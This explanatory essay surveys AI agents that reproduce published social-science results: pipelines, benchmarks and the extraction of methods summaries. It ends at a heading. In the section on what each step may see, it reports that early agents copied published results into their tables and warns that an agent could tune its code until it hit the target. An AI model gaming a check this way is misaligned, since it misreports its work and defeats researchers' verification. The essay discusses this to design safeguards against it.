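# Using AI agents to reproduce published empirical papers

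## The task, its four steps and the files each step needs

Empirical papers in economics and political science usually base their claims on tables of statistical results, which the authors computed by running code on a dataset. Reproducing a paper means obtaining those results again from the same data. Researchers have done this by hand for decades, and since 2024 some have tried giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by reading files, writing code and running it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system. Its agents receive a paper's data and a description of its methods, but not the paper or the original code, and have to write programs that fill in empty copies of the published tables.

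### Reproduction, replication and three kinds of check

Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, use "reproduction" for a check that uses the original study's data and "replication" for a test of the paper's claim on new data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, ran replications of 274 claims and got a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of them. A replication can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the original work, such as a different population. When a reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data, though, the numbers should match, so a mismatch points to a problem in the data files, the code or the description of the method. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. Many journals call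 the data and code that authors deposit a "replication package", and the Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale checks of published papers, has mostly organised reproductions.

Dreber and Johannesson divide reproduction into three kinds. In computational reproducibility (a rerun), someone runs the original code on the original data. In recreate reproducibility (a rebuild), someone has the paper's text and the data but not the analysis code, and must write new code. This second kind also covers people who have the code but not the exact dataset, or who have neither and start from the same raw source. In robustness reproducibility, analysts keep the data and deliberately change the analysis to see whether the result holds under other plausible choices.

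A successful rerun shows that the deposited files yield the published numbers, but the code may still be wrong. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 papers and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, including code that used a different estimator from the one the article reported. A rebuild tests whether a competent stranger could get the numbers from the written description. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, asked 85 human teams to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences, giving some the code and others only a description of the methods and results. The results from teams with the code matched the original somewhat more often (95.7% against 89.3%, where a match means the same sign and the same side of the p-value cutoff).

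Robustness checks need many analysts or many specifications. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. A different number is not an error in such a check. It normally is an error in a rebuild, which aims to match what the authors did, but the two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If a paper omits a detail that the computation needs, whoever rebuilds it has to make a choice, and a sensible choice that differs from the authors' will change the numbers even if nobody misread the text. Dreber and Johannesson themselves place one multi-analyst study of two economics papers in the overlap between rebuilding and robustness testing.

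People want to automate this work because it takes many researchers a lot of time. The paper on the 110 studies, published in *Nature* in April 2026, lists Brodeur and 375 coauthors. Its teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, with a standard deviation of 24. By late 2025 the Institute for Replication had also held 80 "replication games", one-day events at which small teams each take on a paper, with more than 3,500 researchers taking part. In the same issue of *Nature*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a random sample of 600 papers in 62 journals, obtained data for 182 and assessed 551 claims from 143. An agent could do much of that work, but it could not help with the other 418 papers, because the project had no data for them.

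### What a reproduction package holds

A reproduction package is the data, code and documentation that authors deposit with a paper. A complete package starts with the raw data, as the authors collected or downloaded them. Cleaning code merges files, drops unusable records and constructs variables to produce the analysis data. Analysis code then estimates the models and prints the tables. A README usually explains what each file is and in which order to run the programs.

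Most packages are less complete than that. Nearly all the papers that Brodeur and colleagues checked came with cleaned data and the code for the results, but only about 30% also came with the raw data and the cleaning code. If a package holds only cleaned data, the new code starts after the authors' cleaning decisions, and any mistakes in those decisions carry over into the rebuilt tables. Other packages contain no data because a company owns the data or privacy rules forbid sharing. Kohler and colleagues skipped papers with no usable data but kept those with partial data, so some of the tables in their sample may have been impossible to reproduce.

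The code varies just as much. Of the 48 packages in the sample, 27 were mainly in Stata and 13 in R, the two standard statistics languages in these fields. One was in MATLAB, seven mixed languages, and none was mainly in Python, the language the agents write in. The packages average 5,599 lines of code and range from 93 lines, for a study of sugar-industry campaign contributions, to 34,984, for one on beliefs about the gender wage gap.

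### A small regression table

Most of the numbers to be reproduced come from regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one or more other variables. In an invented example, researchers test whether free school breakfasts raise test scores, using data on 4,800 pupils in 120 schools, half of which serve the breakfasts.

| Outcome: test score (0–100) | (1) | (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free breakfast | 2.40*** | 1.50** |
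| | (0.80) | (0.75) |
| Household income (thousands) | | 0.30*** |
| | | (0.10) |
| District fixed effects | No | Yes |
| Observations | 4,800 | 4,650 |

*Standard errors clustered by school in parentheses. \* p < 0.10, \*\* p < 0.05, \*\*\* p < 0.01.*

The coefficient at the top, 2.40, means that pupils in schools with the free breakfast scored 2.40 points higher on average. Column (2) compares pupils with the same household income in the same district, and the gap shrinks to 1.50. The standard error, in parentheses below, measures how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to another. Dividing 1.50 by its standard error, 0.75, gives a ratio of 2.0. That ratio determines the p-value, the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Here it is just under 0.05. The stars abbreviate the p-value on a scale that is common in economics, but some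 papers use a different one, so a careful reader checks the note.

Fixed effects give each district its own baseline, so that a rich district with good schools and good breakfasts does not distort the comparison. Pupils in one school share teachers, and whole schools receive the breakfast, so 4,800 pupils provide less independent information than 4,800 unrelated pupils would. Clustering by school adjusts the standard errors for this without changing the coefficient. Column (2) has fewer observations because 150 pupils have no income record.

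An agent that rebuilds this table has to get each of these choices right. If it didn't cluster the standard errors, it would still find 1.50, but the standard error might be 0.50, which would give the coefficient a third star. If it replaced missing incomes with an average, it would report 4,800 observations in column (2), and the other numbers in that column would probably change too. This table has eight entries, or cells, with computed results, whereas the 48 papers in the Kohler sample have 14,214 in 222 tables, or about 296 per paper.

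### The four steps

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools and runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output or error message, and the model writes its next command, until the model stops. Kohler and colleagues used four scaffolds: the proprietary Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Their tools differ. For example, Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent works mainly through the command line. GPT-5.4 ran in three of the four scaffolds and did not perform equally well in each, so each result applies to a specific combination of model and scaffold.

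The agent that writes the new code is only one part of the system, which works in four steps.

| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | Paper (PDF); reproduction package | Data files; methods summary; published tables in structured form; blinded table templates |
| 2. Reimplementation | Data files; methods summary; blinded table templates | One Python script per table; the rebuilt tables |
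| 3. Evaluation | Rebuilt tables; published tables | Cell-by-cell comparison |
| 4. Explanation | Paper; reproduction package; methods summary; the agent's scripts; comparison | Divergences and their error sources |

The methods summary is a structured description of the data, variables and models, without the results. A blinded table template is a copy of a published table that keeps the labels but omits the results. For the breakfast table, the template would keep the row names, the column numbers and the "No" and "Yes" for fixed effects, and leave the eight results and their stars blank.

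Three terms describe the outputs of the last step, and the forgotten clustering illustrates them. A discrepancy is a difference between two numbers, here the agent's standard error of 0.50 and the paper's 0.75. A divergence is the difference between the agent's code and the authors' code that explains the discrepancy, here the missing clustering. The error source is the point at which the correct instruction was lost. The paper may never have mentioned clustering, the summary may have dropped it, or the agent may have had the instruction and ignored it. For other discrepancies, the source is a data file missing from the package.

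### Which step may see what

| Step | Paper | Original code | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | Yes | File list and README only | Yes |
| 2. Reimplementation | No | No | No |
| 3. Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extraction needs the whole paper, because details of the method appear in table notes and appendices as well as in the methods section. One model call writes a summary of the methods and is instructed to leave out any results, a second transcribes the published tables, and a third identifies the data files from the package's directory listing and README. The call that writes the summary is given only the paper. If it also had the original code, it could fill gaps in the text without reporting them, and the rebuild would no longer test whether the text is sufficient.

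Reimplementation has the strictest limits on what the agent can see. Kohler and colleagues report that agents in early versions of the system had access to the published results and often copied them directly. Copying is easy to recognise once someone reads the script, but it is harder to spot an agent that knows the target and keeps changing its code until it gets there. It could try different clusterings until the standard error was 0.75, and the match would be no evidence about the paper's description. So the agent gets no published numbers, and it does not get the paper either, because the text usually repeats the main ones. The agent may still see sample sizes, because the extraction prompt lists them among the design details to extract.

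The researchers also withhold the original code, because an agent could run it or translate it into Python, and neither would be a rebuild. The agent gets a working folder with a task file, the methods summary, the templates, a link to the data and scaffold-specific instructions. The paper and the full package are elsewhere on the same machine but off limits, and the researchers audit the logs afterwards for breaches.

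Evaluation needs only the published numbers and the agent's. The agent fills in a template with the same rows and columns as the original table, so an ordinary program can compare the two cell by cell, and no language model has to judge whether they look alike. Kohler and colleagues consider this an advantage over most earlier systems because, they argue, language models are poorly validated as graders. The published numbers are a fair target only if the original code produces them, so the team drew its 48 papers from those that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible.

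None of the file restrictions apply in the explanation step. The scripts and rebuilt tables are final by then, so seeing the answers can no longer improve them. The step needs full access because finding a divergence requires both sets of code, and deciding where the instruction was lost also requires the paper and the methods summary.

Isolated from the paper, the agent cannot go back to it when something is unclear, as a person rebuilding a table can, and it cannot recover anything the summary omits. Kohler and colleagues trace some of their failures to incomplete extraction. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) instead let their agent work with the full paper, including the results. But their task is replication, on new data for 19 studies, where the correct coefficients will seldom equal the published ones and a copied number would usually be wrong. Letting the agent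 see the results is much riskier in a reproduction, where the published number is the right answer.

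## Choosing between rerunning the code and rebuilding the analysis

Kohler and colleagues note that most earlier automated systems reran the original authors' code. Rerunning the code is quicker than rebuilding the analysis, but it can't show whether the code does what the article describes, because a rerun doesn't use the description.

### What a match means on each route

In the invented breakfast study, suppose the authors write that they clustered the standard errors by school, but their code clusters them by classroom. The code produced the published standard error of 0.75 in column (2). Rerunning it produces 0.75 again and matches the published table in all eight cells, so the rerun doesn't reveal the mismatch. An agent that rebuilds the analysis from the text would cluster by school and get a different standard error, say 0.90, which would expose the mismatch. The coefficient would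 still be 1.50, but its ratio to the standard error would drop from 2.0 to 1.67, the p-value would rise to about 0.095, and the second star would disappear.

Code with errors often returns the published numbers. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers they checked, yet more than 85% of results were fully reproducible, according to the abstract of their 2024 working paper (reprinted by Marginal Revolution in *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics*, 2024). If both figures refer to the same papers, at least one paper in ten had faulty code that still reproduced in full. A rerun would have missed those errors because it does not require anyone to read the code.

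A successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a successful rerun because it shows that the paper's text was enough to write a second, independent program that produces the same numbers. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret. The agent may have misread a clear instruction, the paper may have left one out, a file may be missing, or the original code may differ from the text. Finding the cause requires checking the original code after the agent has finished.

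| Rerun | Rebuild | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The package works and the text describes the analysis well enough to repeat it |
| Matches | Differs | The text omits or misstates a detail, or the agent made a mistake |
| Differs or crashes | Matches | The fault is in the package, for example an outdated script; the numbers follow from the text and the data |
| Differs or crashes | Differs | Often a missing or altered data file, which stops both routes |

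Both approaches miss some errors, such as cleaning mistakes in a package that holds only cleaned data. Reproducing results from the raw data is much harder. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 recent articles in the journal, checked by 67 teams for the Institute for Replication. Of these articles, 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset and 28.4% from the raw data. A reproduction rate therefore means little unless readers know which file the checkers started from. *Trust in data* (2026), a BishopBlog post about the packages that the World Bank now attaches to its reports, adds that a conclusion may be unjustified even though every number reproduces, because the dataset is flawed or the method doesn't suit the question.

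### When to do one, the other or both

A rerun is enough when the question is about the package itself, as it is for a journal checking files before publication or an author preparing a deposit. Both can still fix what they find. Many of the faults can be found without a language model. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), on the blog The 20% Statistician, describes a tool that looks for data files the code loads but the authors never shared, file paths that exist only on the author's computer, libraries the code never loads, and reported values that no script computes. Its reproducibility module consists entirely of ordinary code and can run locally, which helps when the data must stay on site.

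Rebuilding the analysis is the only option when there is no code to run, as with most older papers and papers whose data are public but whose authors deposited nothing. It can also work at scale where many papers draw on the same databases. Muravyev (2026), as described by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro in a paper discussed below, used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals, starting from the underlying databases instead of replication packages. The pipeline then re-estimated 1,005 of those results on data from after the original sample period, which makes this step a replication rather than a reproduction.

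Doing both a rerun and a rebuild makes sense for a paper that others intend to rely on, such as one that a ministry cites or a research team wants to extend. The rerun should come first, to confirm that the rebuild can fairly be judged against the published numbers. A different agent should then do the rebuild, because an agent that has just run the original scripts can no longer write an independent version.

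The effort and expense involved used to limit both reruns and rebuilds. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes the basic problem as one of incentives, because everyone benefits from verification but whoever does it bears the expense and gets little credit. Even when data and code are available, running and understanding another team's files takes substantial effort. Automation has reduced that effort the most for reruns.

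### A rerun workflow in which the model never computes

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system that takes the PDF of a political science article and tries to reproduce every coefficient in its main regression tables from the article's replication package. No person intervenes during a run.

First, a program searches the paper's PDF for links to a repository, such as the Harvard Dataverse, GitHub or the Open Science Framework, and downloads the package. Earlier versions did not start from the PDF and often downloaded the wrong dataset. Starting from the PDF raised the system's success rate during development from 62.9% to 88.6%.

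A second program then prepares the code. Authors write scripts for their own computers, so a typical Stata file begins by switching to a folder that doesn't exist on other machines. The program replaces these paths with relative ones. It also handles calls to scripts whose names have since changed slightly, converts merge commands from before Stata 11 to the current syntax, and disables commands that draw graphs or wait for a keypress.

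Before the code runs, the system adds instructions to each estimation command so that the command writes its coefficients, standard errors, sample size and clustering to a log. The log holds every regression the package produces, including those not in the article, so the system doesn't have to work out in advance which line of code produces which table. A vision model reads the coefficients from images of the published tables, and an ordinary program matches them to those in the log after rounding to the same number of decimals.

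If more than 80% of the coefficients match, the paper moves to the next stage. Otherwise the system looks for a repairable fault and tries again, up to three times. The limit is a useful safeguard because the published coefficients are available at this point, and with unlimited attempts a system could keep making changes until its results matched them.

The language model, Claude, reads the error messages, chooses among predefined recovery steps and selects which program runs next. Fixed, version-controlled programs transform the data and estimate the statistical models. Claude does not alter their numerical routines, so the same version gives the same numbers for the same package every time. When an error matches one in the system's records, Claude applies the recorded fix. If the error is new, Claude proposes a diagnosis and a fix, which a person reviews before it becomes a rule in the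 next version. The system runs without human help, but people were needed to develop it, and about 40% of the types of problem it can now resolve first turned up during evaluation.

Repairs call for this caution because they can introduce errors silently. Stata keeps a hidden marker of which observations the last regression used, and later commands may refer to it. Xu and Yang found that when a regression failed inside a command that suppresses errors to keep the script running, it corrupted the marker, so later commands could no longer rely on it for the right observations. Their system now removes regressions it doesn't need and reruns the regression that created a marker if the marker is missing. Many of the failures on their list were silent in this way, and only comparisons between stages revealed them.

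### What happened to 384 papers

Xu and Yang identified 3,464 quantitative papers published from 2010 to 2025 in the *American Political Science Review* (APSR), the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) and the *Journal of Politics* (JOP). They sampled eight papers per journal per year, 384 in all.

Of the 384 papers in the sample, 109 had no posted package, and another 24 had packages whose key data were proprietary or restricted. The system could open the data and run the code for the remaining 251. It matched every main-text coefficient in 237 papers, which is 94.4% of those 251 and 61.7% of the whole sample. Either figure can be the right one to quote, depending on whether the reader wants the success rate for papers with complete, accessible packages or for any paper picked from the sample.

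Missing packages and restricted data account for 133 of the 147 papers that fell short. Packages also disappear after publication. A related exercise covered 67 older studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects when the variable of interest is not randomly assigned. The system could no longer find 12 of the packages online, but Xu and Yang had kept copies from an earlier project. With those copies, the system reproduced the benchmark estimates for all 67 studies.

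For the remaining 14 papers, the system had usable materials but still did not match everything. According to the paper-by-paper list in the supplement, the package caused eight of these mismatches. Five packages lack some of the data behind a main table, one contains a data file that won't open, one lacks the code for a model in the main table, and one has code that runs without trouble but produces coefficients that differ from those in the article. Four more mismatches came from limits of the workflow, mostly in tables whose numbers were transformed further after the regression. In another paper, nobody could tell whether the code's output belonged to the main table or the appendix. The last package had fragile old code that the system only partly repaired.

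Rerunning the code for 251 papers revealed one plain contradiction between the authors' code and their published coefficients. Brodeur and colleagues' human teams found coding errors far more often. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that those teams could find errors in code that returned the published numbers, which comparing coefficients can't reveal.

The 94.4% also counts papers after repair. Ten packages stopped with errors on the authors' side, and fixes made nine of them fully reproducible. Several lacked Stata add-on commands that the authors had installed on their own machines. In one, the main script called a script missing from the package, and in another the code used a column name that was not in the data. Without these nine, the rate would have been 90.8%, which still includes packages whose file paths the system had to rewrite. Counting repaired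 packages is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether the results can be recovered, but an editor who wants packages to work as deposited should count them separately.

The rates changed considerably over time. In 2014, 27 political science journals committed to the Data Access and Research Transparency initiative's requirement that authors deposit their data. Xu and Yang compared papers from before and after each journal implemented the requirement (2015 for AJPS and JOP, 2016 for APSR), weighting the sample to reflect how many papers each journal published per year.

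| Journal | Fully reproducible, before | Fully reproducible, after |
|---|---|---|
| APSR | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| AJPS | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| JOP | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| All three | 29.6% | 79.8% |

Most of the early failures are papers with no package at all, so the deposit rules almost certainly helped. Xu and Yang also argue that verification, in which the journal or a contractor runs the files before publication, contributed more to the improvement than archiving did. AJPS began external verification in 2015 and has the highest rate, while APSR began checking around 2021 and has the lowest. But JOP also began its own checks only around 2021, and its rate is close to AJPS's. With only three journals, and overlapping confidence intervals for AJPS and APSR, the data can't separate the effects of the two policies very well.

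The saving in time is less open to argument. For papers that went through full execution, the median run took under ten minutes, and the most complex packages took about an hour. Most of that time was spent downloading files and running the authors' code.

The system checks only the coefficients in main-text regression tables, though. It leaves out standard errors, descriptive tables, figures and simulation results, so it would compare three of the eight numbers in the breakfast table. It also doesn't handle analyses that need very long computations or fetch public data missing from the package, even where a patient researcher could have downloaded them.

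### One missing file in a study of vote buying

Xu and Yang trace one paper through the system. Rueda (2017) studies whether smaller polling stations in Colombia make vote buying easier. The reasoning is that a broker who pays for votes can infer more from a small station's results. Station size may be related to other things that affect vote buying, so Rueda uses the maximum size set by the election authorities as an instrument for actual size.

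The system ran all 25 Stata scripts in the package and compared the results with 35 coefficients in five regression tables. Of these, 31 (88.6%) matched. The entire run, including some further diagnostic tests, took less than four minutes.

All four unmatched coefficients depend on one file, final_LAPOP.dta, which holds individual responses to a Latin American public opinion survey. The survey's owners restrict access, so Rueda could not include the file in a public package. Three of the coefficients make up one table, and the fourth is one of five entries in another table, where the other four matched. Every coefficient the system could compute matched the article.

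This paper's verdict is "largely reproducible", the label for anything above 80% and below 100%. The label describes the outcome correctly but is a poor guide to the cause. If the article had only 15 coefficients, the same missing file would have left 11 matches out of 15, or 73%, and the verdict would have been "partially reproducible". A paper with four wrong coefficients and no missing data would have received the same label as Rueda's. Anyone reading many of these verdicts will learn more from the column of reasons than from the percentage.

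An agent rebuilding the study from the text would have been stuck at the same four coefficients. But it could have tested whether Rueda's description of the instrument, controls and sample is enough to arrive at the other 31, which the rerun did not test. Xu and Yang's system took one step in that direction by using R to re-estimate the eight instrumental-variable regressions in the main tables, and it got the same results as the Stata code. This rules out a quirk of one statistics program, but the R version takes its specification from the original code, so it would repeat any mistake there.

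### Scoring the agents on papers that are known to work

Xu and Yang's figures reflect both the packages and the particular system that processed them. When that system fails to reproduce a paper, either the authors or the system can be at fault, and it took a human review of the failures to tell which. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, wanted to measure only the agents, so they resolved doubts about the packages beforehand.

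The SocSci-Repro-Bench benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. For 211 tasks, people had run the code by hand three times and got identical results. The other ten cannot be completed because data or code are missing, and the correct answer is to report that. Any wrong answer therefore counts against the agent.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents received anonymised packages and no article, worked without web access or human help, and could install software. Each agent worked through the full set of packages three times.

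| Average of three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no usable output | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |

Much of the difference came from whether the agents could get the code to run. The packages had the usual faults, such as missing libraries, outdated functions and paths to folders on someone else's computer. Claude Code worked around these faults in every case, but Codex often didn't, even though its prompt included extra guidance on writing a script that would run. Codex had the most trouble with Stata, where 38.9% of tasks produced no output. When Alizadeh and colleagues excluded the tasks where the code failed to run, Codex still got about a quarter of the rest wrong.

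We can use the 93.4% score to estimate how often an agent will raise a false alarm. The researchers warn against reading it as the share of social science that reproduces, since they selected the tasks because they already knew the right answer to each. If 90 of 100 results from ordinary packages reproduce, an agent that gets 93% of those 90 right will wrongly report about six as failures. If it also catches all ten that don't reproduce, it raises 16 alarms, more than a third of them false. With Codex's accuracy, false alarms would outnumber true ones by more than three to one. Unfiltered packages are probably messier than those in the benchmark, so the real proportions could be worse. A reported failure should therefore be checked before anyone writes to the authors.

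These agents also have more freedom than the model in Xu and Yang's system. They can rewrite scripts as they see fit, which is how Claude Code got through every package. But readers have to inspect the agent's changes to know whether the numbers come from the authors' analysis or a modified version. A fixed set of repair rules is easier to audit but covers fewer cases.

Scores on this kind of task were far lower not long ago. On CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of reruns in computer science, social science and medicine, the best initial result on the hardest tier was 19%, from an agent using GPT-4o. Alizadeh and colleagues report that a later evaluation with the same scaffold reached 51.1% with Claude Opus 4.1. On REPRO-Bench, which covers only social science papers, the best result was 36.6%. The tasks differ too much to compare these scores directly, and part of the jump must come from the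 careful selection in SocSci-Repro-Bench. CORE-Bench agents were also at a disadvantage because the software around the model often had to be tailored to the task at that time to get good results.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles

The largest rerun so far seems to contradict everything above. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected all the packages they could find for articles since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general-interest economics journals, 4,452 in total. Their workflow reran the calculations, compared them with the published findings and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. That is 78%, whereas Xu and Yang found some shortfall in under 6% of papers with usable materials. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does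 not endorse the results.)

The two studies count different things. Xu and Yang check the coefficients in the main text's regression tables. Schwartz and colleagues include online appendices, which in economics can be longer than the article and which editors and referees usually check less closely. They also count every article with a flag anywhere, so one differing number in a long appendix is enough to put an article among the 3,460.

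A low error rate per number can still lead to a high share of flagged articles, because the more numbers an article has, the more likely at least one won't match. Suppose each published number had a 0.5% chance of not matching, independently of the others. An article with 35 numbers to check, as in the Rueda case, would have a 16% chance of at least one mismatch. With 300 numbers, the chance would be 78%. This is only an illustration, since real mismatches come in clusters, as when one missing file spoils a whole table.

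The samples also differ. Xu and Yang's 94.4% excludes 24 packages with restricted data, as well as simulations and very long computations. Economics journals publish a lot of work that relies on both confidential records and heavy computation, and some of the packages in the newer study date from long before those journals had data editors. Brodeur and colleagues also had favourable conditions for their 85%. They describe their sample as highly selective, because the journals they targeted enforce their data policies, and call the resulting rates a possible "optimistic upper bound".

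How worrying the 78% is depends mostly on how large a difference must be for the workflow to flag it. A last digit that changes with the software version and a coefficient with the wrong sign are both discrepancies in the ordinary sense, and a count of articles gives them equal weight. Some flags will also be mistakes by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues treat the reproduction step partly as a test of whether the workflow interprets the original code correctly, and they are still correcting the workflow as they learn from individual cases. Computation for the appendices is less complete than for the articles, so the total may still change. For now, 3,460 is best understood as the number of articles that warrant checking.

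A separate review of the same kind of paper found a grave error in only one paper in ten. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on the review, in which the research-verification firm Refine examined 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person went over the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. Apart from the grave errors, these concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text. Refine's review was broader than a rerun, so the proportion may not hold for the 3,460, but it suggests that most flagged articles will turn out to have minor problems.

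Once a calculation runs, Schwartz and colleagues' workflow can also change it. In 963 of the 1,908 articles where they tried this, removing a single unit of data moved a reported estimate by more than 100%. But a small change can double an estimate that is close to zero, and an article with dozens of estimates is more likely to contain one. In 1,535 articles the workflow found a way to restructure the code for faster computation, which Schwartz and colleagues call a "reimplementation". Unlike the reimplementation in Kohler and colleagues' system, this one starts from the article's original code. If the faster version returns the same numbers, that is good evidence about the programming, but it doesn't show whether the article explains the method.

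## Extracting the methods, the empty tables and the data

Kohler and colleagues prepared the methods summary, table templates and data files once per paper and gave the same ones to every agent, so a mistake at this stage affects all the agents.

Other systems also treat extraction as a separate step. *REPA*, a 2026 system that reproduces text-classification experiments in machine learning, has one stage for extracting the protocol and another for preparing the inputs. With GPT-4o, it replicated eight of ten well-documented papers, while direct prompting replicated none. That comparison tests all four stages together, so it doesn't measure how much extraction contributed.

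### What goes into the methods summary

One model call reads the article's PDF and fills in a fixed set of fields. Some fields describe the whole paper: the research questions, the setting, the data sources, the period they cover and the general processing steps. These steps should take a reader from the data files to the analysis sample, so they include which files to merge and on which key, how to construct each variable, how to handle missing values and outliers, and which records to drop.

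Other fields belong to a single table, such as its headers, row labels, panels, caption, notes and any filters that apply only there. The most detailed fields describe a single regression. For column (2) of the invented breakfast table, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Linear regression (ordinary least squares) |
| Outcome | `test_score`, from 0 to 100 |
| Main variable | `free_breakfast`, 1 if the pupil's school serves free breakfasts, otherwise 0 |
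| Controls | `hh_income`, household income in thousands |
| Fixed effects | District |
| Standard errors | Clustered by school |
| Sample | Pupils with a test score and an income record; N = 4,650 |
| Equation | score = β × breakfast + γ × income + district effect + error |

Column (1) needs its own entry in the summary because it has no income control or district effects and includes the 150 pupils without an income record. Authors often describe such differences in half a sentence or show them only in the table. If one entry covered both columns, the agent would probably get one of them wrong.

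The summary also has to define every variable, including its coding, unit, sign convention and omitted category, where the paper gives them. The model may have to combine this information from the methods section, a table note and an appendix. Units are easy to overlook. If the paper reports dollars and the data file is in cents, an otherwise correct regression can return a coefficient that is off by a factor of 100.

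Cross-references need the same treatment, because the agent can't look up "controls listed in Table A3". Kohler and colleagues instruct the model to follow every reference and copy what it finds into the summary. This works if the appendix is in the article's PDF. If the list is in a separate online appendix, as it often is in economics, someone has to supply that file too.

The model also has to name each control variable, because a label such as "socio-demographic controls" is too vague. If five variables could plausibly fit that label, there are 31 ways to include at least one of them, even before deciding whether to enter age as a number or in brackets. The agent would pick one of these, and its coefficients could differ from the published ones even if it followed the summary.

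Sample restrictions cause similar trouble. Here is a vague one for the breakfast study, followed by one that an agent could use:

- **Vague:** Pupils with complete records.
- **Usable:** Pupils with a non-missing `test_score` and `hh_income`. Treat an income of 9999 as missing. Applies to column (2) only. N = 4,650.

The first version leaves the agent to guess which records must be complete. It could, for example, drop pupils with no recorded birthday and shrink the sample. Kohler and colleagues include a real example in their instructions to the model. They label "among invalidated respondents" a bad entry. The good entry adds the formula that determines who counts as invalidated, the section of the paper that defines it, and the expected number of people, 1,365.

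The summary shouldn't add details that the paper doesn't mention. When the model defines variables, its instructions are to include only what the paper states explicitly. A plausible guess would read like a fact from the paper, and the agent would have no reason to question it. The one exception is for papers with no explicit equation. The model then writes one from the prose, and that equation may be more definite than anything in the paper.

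### Details that no summary can recover

Even a perfect summary contains only what the authors wrote down. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents could reproduce results from such a description for one paper, Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 estimates from two of its tables, varied how much information the agents received, and ran each agent ten times at each level.

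From the methods text alone, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 68.6% of the estimates, and Codex for 77.8%. But only about 1% or fewer exactly matched the printed estimate, test statistic and stars. Once the agents also had the original code, practically everything matched.

Alizadeh and colleagues traced the persistent misses they inspected mainly to four choices that appear in neither the article nor its supplement. One is how to handle a household income of 999,996 in the 1996 survey. This value means that the person gave no answer, but an agent that doesn't know this may treat it as a real income. Another is how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force. Agents made such choices differently across runs, so the sample for a given outcome varied by up to about 1,000 respondents.

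The researchers had told the agents which survey column held each variable, how to align the country codes of the two survey waves, and that the immigration figures were from the year before each survey. A pipeline that uses only the article would lack this information. A codebook, which lists what the values in a data file mean, would fill some of the gaps, so it should go into the agent's data folder whenever the package has one. It would explain the 999,996, but not what the authors did with those respondents.

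### Keeping the results out of the summary

The model that writes the summary has read the results, so it could easily repeat them. Kohler and colleagues forbid it to include coefficients, standard errors, p-values, significance stars, effect sizes or any description of an effect's direction or size. They then check the table descriptions for numerals. This check is useful, but it misses phrases such as "the positive effect of free breakfasts" and flags harmless numbers such as years and age limits.

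The agent still receives some information about the results because its task file includes the paper's title. One paper in the sample is called "Decentralization Can Increase Cooperation Among Public Officials", which reveals the sign to expect in the main table. The title also makes it easier for a model to recall the paper from its training data. Removing titles would be an easy improvement, and the research question could be phrased neutrally.

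Sample sizes are harder to handle because the summary may include a number that the template asks the agent to fill in, such as the 4,650 pupils in column (2). Observation counts make up about 12% of the table cells in the study. When the summary contains the count, a match in that cell is weak evidence, because the agent could have copied it.

I would still include the sample sizes in the summary, because they help an agent find the right sample without revealing the effect. An agent told to expect 4,650 pupils that finds 4,800 can look for the rule it missed before it runs any regression. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) let agents that rebuild datasets for finance papers compare them with the published sample sizes and descriptive statistics, but the agents that prepare the data may not regress any outcome on the treatment. I would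 score the observation counts separately.

### Testing a summary in plain prose

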